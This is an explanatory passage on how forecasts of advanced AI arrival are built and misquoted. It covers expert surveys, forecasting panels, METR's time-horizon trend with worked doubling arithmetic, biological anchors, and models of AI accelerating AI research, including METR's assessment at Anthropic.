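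The problem was visible before 2023. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which announced the previous survey, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059 and noted that this figure "biasedly" left out the questions about jobs, which had drawn much later dates in 2016. Most people who quote the surveys still use only the date for tasks. Advocates of urgent action have an obvious reason to prefer this earlier date, and sceptics could just as easily quote the date for jobs, 2116.

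With either wording, respondents in 2023 gave, on average, at least a 10% chance that machines would reach the milestone by 2037. This is the best result to use for a reader who needs only one from the survey. It rules out the claim that researchers see full automation as a fantasy, but it provides little evidence about whether the next two years are dangerous.

### Old answers in new warnings

The average date for HLMI barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the final analysis of the 2022 survey (2060), then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. The date for full automation of labour moved later between 2016 and 2022, from 2138 to 2164, and then earlier, to 2116, in 2023.

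Descriptions of such changes can exaggerate them. The 2022 announcement said that the time until HLMI had shortened by about eight years since 2016, from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed since 2016, so the expected date had moved only two years earlier.

The average shifted by 13 years between two surveys, so the 2023 answers may be badly out of date by December 2026. The 10% date also becomes misleading as time passes. In October 2023, "10% by 2027" covered a little over four years, and three of those have passed without HLMI. If the respondents thought the risk was the same throughout that period, and nothing had since changed their minds, they would now put the chance of HLMI by the end of 2027 at just under 3%. A great deal has happened since, and many of them would presumably give a higher figure. But a campaigner who says in December 2026 that researchers see "a 10% chance by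 next year" is attributing to them a forecast they never made.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. Its full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers were 21 months old when the report came out, and a warning that cites them in December 2026 as the latest expert view relies on what researchers thought two years earlier.

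### Panels that forecast again and again

One way to keep survey answers current is to repeat the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry. The panel has more than 300 experts, as well as superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.

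AI Impacts surveys new respondents each time, so a change in its dates may come from different people answering as well as from experts changing their minds. LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly. The Institute chose the panel's experts, which reduces self-selection but makes the panel depend more on whom the Institute considers an expert.

Forecasting panels include superforecasters because AI researchers may lack forecasting skill. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that were settled within about two years, such as elections and conflicts, where the past is a fairly good guide. It isn't clear that the same habits work for a technology that may change faster than anything in those records. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months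 more than AI experts had. That is a reason not to treat them as neutral judges in this debate, though 18 months is a short test.

LEAP's best-known result also shows how easily a panel's answer can change meaning when reported to the public. The Institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform much. *Introducing LEAP* announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress by 2030.

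A reader noticed that the Institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. The answers were therefore not the probabilities of the scenarios. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 23%, and so does an expert who sees a 23% chance that AI will advance so obviously fast that every panellist chooses it. Yet the first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The Institute later corrected its wording, but by then people had repeated the 23% as a probability.

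The Institute sensibly asked in this way because no official statistic will show whether progress was "rapid", and a later vote of the panel at least gives the question an answer. But the scenario combines several achievements that need not arrive together. If AI outperforms every programmer by 2030 but still writes poor novels, panellists could reasonably disagree about which scenario has occurred. Someone concerned about an intelligence explosion would care about the programming and the research, and hardly at all about the novels.

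LEAP has since asked about timing more directly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about when the rapid scenario will arrive. Even answers this recent can miss important evidence. The panel answered about half a year before the run of mathematical results that helped persuade Christiano that the danger was close.

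Metaculus, a forecasting website, comes closest to a continuous survey. Anyone can register, make a forecast and revise it at any time. The site combines the forecasts into a running median that gives more weight to recent ones, so it responds quickly to news. The forecasters are volunteers with an interest in the subject. Some are AI researchers but many are not, so a newspaper that attributes a Metaculus date to "AI experts" misdescribes its source.

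Two Metaculus questions are cited as "the AGI date", and it matters a lot which one a speaker means. The easier one concerns a "weakly general" system and uses the short list of tests that critics of the 10% treaty deadline object to. The harder one requires a single system to hold a two-hour conversation, including images and sound, without the judges recognising it as a machine. The same system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from the instructions.

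The model car requirement makes the harder question partly a forecast about robotics. If AI took over AI research while robots still struggled to handle small parts, Metaculus would not yet count AGI as having arrived. Under the easier question, Metaculus could count AGI as having arrived too soon, so neither date marks the event that most deadline claims are about.

At the end of 2024, the median forecast for the harder question was in the early 2030s, about 15 years earlier than the 2047 date AI Impacts calculated from its 2023 survey. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, because the survey's high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to beat people at every task, while the forecasting question covers only four. The forecasters were also not the researchers who took the survey, and they had seen another year of progress. Nobody can say how much each difference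 contributes, so the two dates don't show that forecasters are more alarmed than researchers.

### When "experts" set the deadline

Suppose a speaker says in December 2026 that "experts give AI a 10% chance of overtaking us by next year", citing the 2023 survey. An accurate version would be longer. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, and about one in seven of those it contacted replied. Averaging the curves fitted to their answers gives a 10% chance that by 2027 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, provided nothing disrupted science. Other respondents, who were asked about jobs instead of tasks, gave a 10% chance by 2037.

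Few speakers will give all these details in a speech, but a listener can recover most of them by asking who the experts were, when they answered and exactly what they were predicting. The date of the answers is the easiest to check and often the most damaging to the claim. If the speaker can't say which milestone the experts meant, the figure could be off by decades, as the survey questions about tasks and jobs show.

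Several expert dates may not be separate pieces of evidence. Ten articles that cite 2047 all rely on one calculation from one survey. Researchers, superforecasters and Metaculus users also read the same news and one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each group had reached its view independently.

These surveys are reasonable evidence that many people who understand the technology take early dates seriously. AI Impacts argues that even rough guesses are useful because policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future. A rough estimate of a 10% chance of an early date is enough to justify starting measures that are cheap or take a long time. But a government can't use the surveys to determine whether it has 100 weeks or 500, because changing the question's wording moved the researchers' answer by more than 3,000 weeks.

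## Getting a date by extending a trend

A forecaster can estimate a date by measuring how fast AI has improved and assuming the trend will continue. Chan and colleagues got the only date they give, mid-2028, this way. The trend people extend most often is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in March 2025. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting METR's chart on X, usually to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

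### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One task that takes about an hour is writing a program to convert data from one format to another, and one that takes eight hours is making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A computer scores every task.

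METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of successful attempts using the geometric mean, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary mean is. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. Each AI model then attempts the same tasks several times.

METR next fits a logistic curve for each model, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% success on the shortest tasks to nearly 0% on the longest. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, a hypothetical model that completed 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks would have a time horizon of two hours. METR then plots the models' horizons against their release dates, with the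 horizons on a scale where equal steps represent equal multiples, and draws a straight line through the leading models. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

The term "time horizon" misleads many people. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that it is not how long an AI can work on its own, and that models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

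### From about an hour to 27 hours

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the leading models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months. Going from 50 minutes to 27 hours takes five doublings, or one every four months over the 20 months between the reports. That is closer to the faster rate, though the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

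The full title of the November update adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR (2026) had already expanded the task set in January, from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, the estimates for the best models were very rough. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

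Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gives the reasons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026): METR had few very long tasks, it had estimated the lengths of more of them than it had timed, and the best models were close to completing all of its tasks. In April, Lee warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

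New tasks extend the range, but making them takes a lot of skilled work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours. People are also becoming less useful as a comparison, because models now usually match or beat them on METR's coding and optimisation tasks.

METR has therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues see improvement on work that is hard to score. But METR can fit a success curve only to tasks where it can tell whether an attempt succeeded, so the 27-hour figure covers only checkable work.

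### From a horizon to a number of weeks

Turning the trend into a countdown takes one line of arithmetic:

> weeks left = doubling time in weeks × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the target. A work-month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings above 27 hours, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings above. The table also includes a 40-year career. Dates in the table are counted from 20 November 2026.

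| Target | Hours | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month | 167 | 2.6 | 41 weeks (September 2027) | 80 weeks (June 2028) |
| Work-year | 2,000 | 6.2 | 97 weeks (September 2028) | 189 weeks (July 2030) |
| 40-year career | 80,000 | 11.5 | 181 weeks (May 2030) | 351 weeks (August 2033) |

"Fewer than 100 weeks" can therefore follow from a real trend, if the speaker uses the recent doubling time and chooses the work-year as the target. But in 97 weeks the trend reaches a test result, in which an AI completes half of a set of year-long, mostly software tasks. METR's data can't show that people lose their influence over AI at that moment. The same measurements give 41 weeks if the danger starts at a work-month, and 181 weeks if AI must first manage the work of a whole career.

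Errors in the current horizon have a limited effect on the projected date, because doubling the horizon brings the date forward by only one doubling time, about 16 weeks at the recent rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. If METR's timings were systematically off by as much as one person's speed typically differs from another's, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, and every date in the 3.6-month column would move by about 19 weeks.

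METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, although only 286 of 558 timed attempts at its longer tasks succeeded. Accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%, which makes the dates 6 to 9 weeks earlier. The confidence intervals have a larger effect. At 3.6 months per doubling, the two ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 give dates 57 weeks apart.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. He could not test whether METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which could have introduced bias.

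### Which part of the past to extend

The choice of period changes the date much more. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer historical trend. At those rates, a 27-hour time horizon would reach a work-year in 120, 164 and 186 weeks, compared with 97 weeks at the rate in METR's November update.

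A trend fitted to a short period reflects how companies build AI now, but it rests on so few models that a single unusually good release can change its slope. A longer period includes more models, but companies trained many of them in ways they have since abandoned. The recent speed-up does not look like chance, because Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found acceleration on three separate measures of capability. All three emphasize programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth test, which does not give models external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. The fast rate is therefore reasonable for predicting progress on software tasks with checkable answers, but much less reliable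 for anything else.

A forecaster also has to decide whether the doubling time will stay the same. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would reach a work-year in 75 weeks and become infinite by week 157. If each took 10% longer, the horizon would reach a work-year in 126 weeks.

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fitted much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. A later analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, compares steady doubling with two accelerating curves and finds that the measurements aren't enough to distinguish them. The choice of curve affects the date more when the target is further away. Steady doubling puts a one-month horizon in September 2028, while the accelerating curves put it in November 2027 and January 2028. For a horizon of 125 years,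 the dates run from December 2029 to July 2032.

An AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, because no task would be too long for it. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, which is one reason *AI 2027* expected the trend to speed up. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* judges that METR's data do not yet support a speed-up very well. Another reason to expect one is that AI has begun to speed up AI research, which led Lifland and colleagues to shorten their forecasts in November 2026.

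Equal percentage increases in task length may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As a result, models that progressed through the 2-to-30-minute range appear to have improved faster than they did, and a trend line fitted through those years is a little too steep.

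### Half the time or four times in five

METR also reports the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Kwa and colleagues found that these horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons and grew at a similar rate. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% moves the projected date for work-year tasks from 97 weeks away to 134.

The success rate that matters depends on how the AI is used. A 50% rate may be enough for a company that can check the results and try again, or for an attacker who needs to succeed only once. An employer who wants to leave a year-long project to an AI without supervision would need much more than 80%. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

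"80%" also has two meanings. METR's figure is roughly the length at which a model succeeds four times in five on a task of typical difficulty for that length. The other meaning is the length at which the model succeeds on 80% of tasks picked at random. That length is shorter, because some short tasks are unusually hard and the model fails them every time. The analysis of METR's trajectories estimates that it is about a tenth as long, which would add another year to the countdown at the recent rate. METR (2026) reviewed its own modelling assumptions for a different problem and thought its 80% horizons might be about 20% too short, but it was very unsure.

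*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that a fixed success rate becomes an unfair standard as tasks get longer, since skilled people also succeed less often. Comparing models with the human success rate at each task length suggests that AI will reach human level around 2026 or 2027. METR gives little weight to its human success rates because the people it paid had weak incentives to finish the longest tasks. If many of them gave up, the comparison makes AI look closer to human level than it is.

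### Why percentages are hard to extend

Most tests of AI, called benchmarks, report only the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Extending a line through these percentages works badly, because scores hardly move while a test is far too hard, rise quickly once some questions come within reach, and flatten again near 100%. Suppose a model's ability improves by the same amount each year and its yearly scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A forecaster who extends the first year's gain of 10 points will expect the model to need more than eight further years to reach 98%, when it needs only three. Someone who sees only the last two scores will think that progress has stalled. Errors in a test make the top of the range even less informative, since a model can't score 100% if some of the official answers are wrong.

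The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, avoids part of this problem by combining dozens of benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how sharply scores rise as capability grows:

> expected score = S(steepness × (capability − difficulty))

S is the S-shaped function that METR also uses, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. No model has to take every test. If one model takes tests A and B, and another takes B and C, test B links A and C. As models approach 100% on an easy test, the differences between them show up on harder tests. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index for its models.

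The index has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets the scale by assigning fixed values to two models. A rise of ten points means nothing until someone relates it to a task people care about. The index also inherits any bias in its benchmarks, which favour questions with clear answers. Plotted over time, the index rises gently, while time horizons in hours rise more and more steeply. Part of that contrast comes from the units. The step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a little over one doubling, but it added more hours than all earlier progress combined.

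### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, which is rare at work. The people METR times also don't know the project the way an employee would. On a small set of software fixes from METR's own projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held for long tasks, a task that takes a contractor a work-year would take an experienced employee 111 to 400 hours, or about 3 to 10 working weeks.

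Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks. If that continues, models will reach a given level of performance later on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes this with new figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He compares the horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch index with the horizons AI achieved on the staff's own work. At 80% success, the expected horizons were 33 times as long as the actual ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a lag of 79 to 84 weeks. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly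 between June and October 2026 than the charts imply.

This is strong evidence against treating METR's hours as hours of ordinary research, but the factors of 33 and 41 are less certain. Naam reconstructed the expected horizons from an index instead of using METR's measurements, and four months is a short period for judging a trend. Also, no AI can reach the 80% level if more than a fifth of the tasks that staff hand over have no solution, whatever their length.

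The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. In the OpenAI data that Naam uses, AI agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon is therefore near two to four hours, which is 7 to 14 times shorter than METR's 27 hours, or about a year behind at the recent rate of growth. On these figures, a speaker who says AI will do a year of real research within 100 weeks should add at least another year.

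### Whether money and computing power can keep growing

A trend continues only as long as its causes do. The horizon has grown partly because companies have used much more computing power to train each generation of models. Kwa and colleagues cite an earlier trend of this kind, in which the computation used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. If it had kept doubling at that rate until the end of 2026, it would have grown about 300 million times. A run that cost $1 million in 2018 would have cost about $300 trillion at the same prices, more than the world economy produces in a year. Cheaper chips could not have offset that increase. Computation kept growing after 2018, but much more slowly.

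Reinforcement learning may follow the same course. A company that spends 1% of its training computation on it can raise that share to 50%, a fiftyfold increase, but it can do this only once. After that, the computation spent on reinforcement learning grows only as fast as the total budget. Early in 2026, one analyst saw that the horizon was growing tenfold a year and expected this limit to slow it in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then.

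A slowdown could matter even if it isn't sudden. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months for one more year and every seven months after that, it reaches a work-year after 140 weeks instead of 97. It still reaches a work-month after 41 weeks, because that falls within the first year. Extrapolating to a nearer target is safer because the trend has less time to change.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when companies could afford to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She had no trend in time horizons to extend, and no AI was close enough to human ability to measure in that way. Her model is known as biological anchors because it estimates the computation needed by comparison with living things.

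The lowest anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations (around 10¹⁵ per second for about a billion seconds, or 30 years). The highest is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. The anchors in between are estimates for training artificial neural networks of roughly the brain's capacity, and they vary with how long a task the network must finish before it gets feedback on whether it did well. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, which produced a wide spread of possible requirements.

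She then extended three trends: computation would get cheaper, companies would spend more on it, and better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The forecast date is the year when the largest affordable training run meets the computation requirement. Because estimates of that requirement vary, the model gives a cumulative probability for each year, which is 10% by 2031 and reaches 50% in the early 2050s.

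The blogger Scott Alexander later concluded that most of the model had held up. Cotra had predicted the size of the largest training run of 2025 almost exactly. Her mistake was to assume that better algorithms would halve the necessary computation every two to three years, when the true rate was much faster. Halving the requirement every two and a half years reduces it 16-fold in a decade, while cutting it to a third every year reduces it about 59,000-fold. Correcting that one input gives a considerably earlier date.

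Alexander defends Cotra on the grounds that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, though she did round its figure down. One critic suspects that, with a faster rate, Cotra might have adjusted other inputs until the date sounded reasonable again, without meaning to mislead anyone. When she later moved her forecast earlier, she listed about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so the model did leave room for adjustment. The suspicion is almost impossible to test, but a modeller can guard against such adjustments by publishing the inputs before calculating the date.

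The input to Cotra's forecast with the least evidence had one of the largest effects on the result, but many readers remembered only the median. Her view has since changed substantially. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the current acceleration compounds.

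## Modelling how AI speeds up AI research

Cotra's "within a year" depends on the feedback loop between better AI and faster research. Suppose, in an invented example, that a milestone is 24 months away at the pace before AI began to help. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the speed-up stays at that level, the milestone arrives in 14 months. If the extra 0.7 doubles every five months, because each generation of AI helps more than the last, it arrives in less than ten months. If the speed-up falls back to 1.2 times, it arrives in 20 months. The shortest deadlines therefore depend on how large the speed-up is today and how quickly it grows, and both are hard to measure.

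### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project has the best-known model of this loop. *AI 2027* was mainly a story, with numerical forecasts in its appendices. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives one of the story's details a probability of only 10 or 20%, because anything so specific is unlikely. The AI Futures Model, which the project published in December 2025, took over from the forecasts in the appendices. Its central quantity is effective compute:

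> effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

Training compute is the number of operations a company uses to train an AI, and software efficiency is how much capability its algorithms get from each operation. Effective compute is the two multiplied together, so a company with twice the training compute and algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute.

In the model, software improves through labour (human and AI), computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Each improvement makes the next one harder to find. For each small time step, the model calculates how capable AI is, how much it helps researchers, and how much the software improves as a result. The improved software then feeds into the next step.

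The first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. After that, coding slows research much less, and the pace depends mostly on research taste and computing power. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when the company could do without human researchers, followed by Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

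Nobody knows the right values for the inputs, so each forecaster gives a range for each one. A computer then runs the model many times, drawing new values from the ranges each time, to produce a spread of dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say their dates assume companies go as fast as technically feasible. In August they also changed their model so that a software improvement takes effect only after a company has trained a new AI with it, which makes a very fast explosion less likely.

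### Three ways to date the automation of coding

One of the model's inputs is how much effective compute an AC requires, which the forecasters estimated using only METR's time horizons until August. They choose the horizon at which AI could replace programmers and work out when the trend reaches it. They admit that this method has two serious weaknesses: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up.

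The choice of horizon alone can move the date. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, that judgement brought the date forward by about six months.

The method that Lifland and his co-authors now prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extend the trend in uplift minus 1:

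> months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put AC 21 months away, in May 2028. The table shows how the result changes when one input changes, with time counted from mid-August 2026.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
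|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2, from METR's trial | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 1.04, from METR's trial | 5 months | 20 | About May 2030 |

The present uplift makes the most difference in the table, and it is hard to measure. METR compared how long developers took with and without AI and found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2. METR (2026) considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. It had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up.

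Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's impressions. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them three times as fast. They put the uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 by March 2027. Uplift minus 1 doubled in about seven months over the first year, but their forecast implies a doubling time of more than 20 months for the second. At that rate, uplift would not reach 20 until 2033. Value differs from coding speed, but people who use the tools evidently don't all expect the steady doubling that the method assumes.

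Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Its staff survey found an average uplift of 4x. Redwood Research responded sceptically in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asking what the survey question was and how long people had spent on it. Lifland and his co-authors point out that a constant exaggeration would matter less for the doubling time than for the level. But if staff exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic, the doubling time is wrong too.

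The third method uses the revenue of AI companies, which has the advantage of measuring what customers have actually paid. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead noted in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had kept growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product, and none of these limits what a company's own researchers can do with AI.

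The three methods gave similar dates for AC, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the thresholds without knowing one another's results.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, changed the forecasts more than any of these refinements. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, whose combined hours came to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. One team member had declined a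 job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Much of this evidence comes from internal models. METR dated each one from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so the analysis includes models never released to the public.

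Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. With other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the scores about equally well. The ratio drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

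A single jump could also look like a faster trend. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a new and apparently larger kind of model, scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, or about five months' progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model that came out later, was only one point above the line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI), finds that a jump with no change of pace could explain the public models alone, but the internal models rule it out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well, which would make the acceleration real but smaller.

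METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on tasks with clear instructions about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most, but not all, of the team agreed, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

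Outsiders can't check the most important steps. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold research back. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The public evidence supports some acceleration fairly well, but readers who accept the 80% figure are relying mostly on METR's judgement.

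The exact figure matters for policy as well as forecasts, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The company said publicly in August that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2, but METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same document, as Brinsa reports. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed an early warning threshold.

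### From twice as fast to a factor of 1.7

Forecasters who model the loop need only the part of the acceleration that AI causes. Lifland and colleagues estimated in November that METR's findings imply a speed-up from AI of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives the same result. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above it, and AI accounts for 80% of the excess:

> speed-up from AI = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

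Dividing the acceleration proportionally instead, as 1.9 to the power of 0.8, gives 1.67, so the method of division hardly matters. The two estimates that go into it matter a great deal:

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up from AI, if AI causes 50% of the excess | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of the alternative assumptions) | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.20 | 1.32 |
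| 1.63 (after a one-time jump) | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 2.8 (top of the 95% interval) | 1.90 | 2.44 |

Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 requires a far greater speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra explains why, using a doubling of progress as the example. Capability grows through better software and more training compute, and AI research speeds up only the software. If software used to provide between half and two-thirds of progress, it must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If software progress depends equally on labour and computing power, through the square root of each, labour must speed up by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra uses a slightly wider range of 2 to 3 for software, which gives 4 to 9 for labour.

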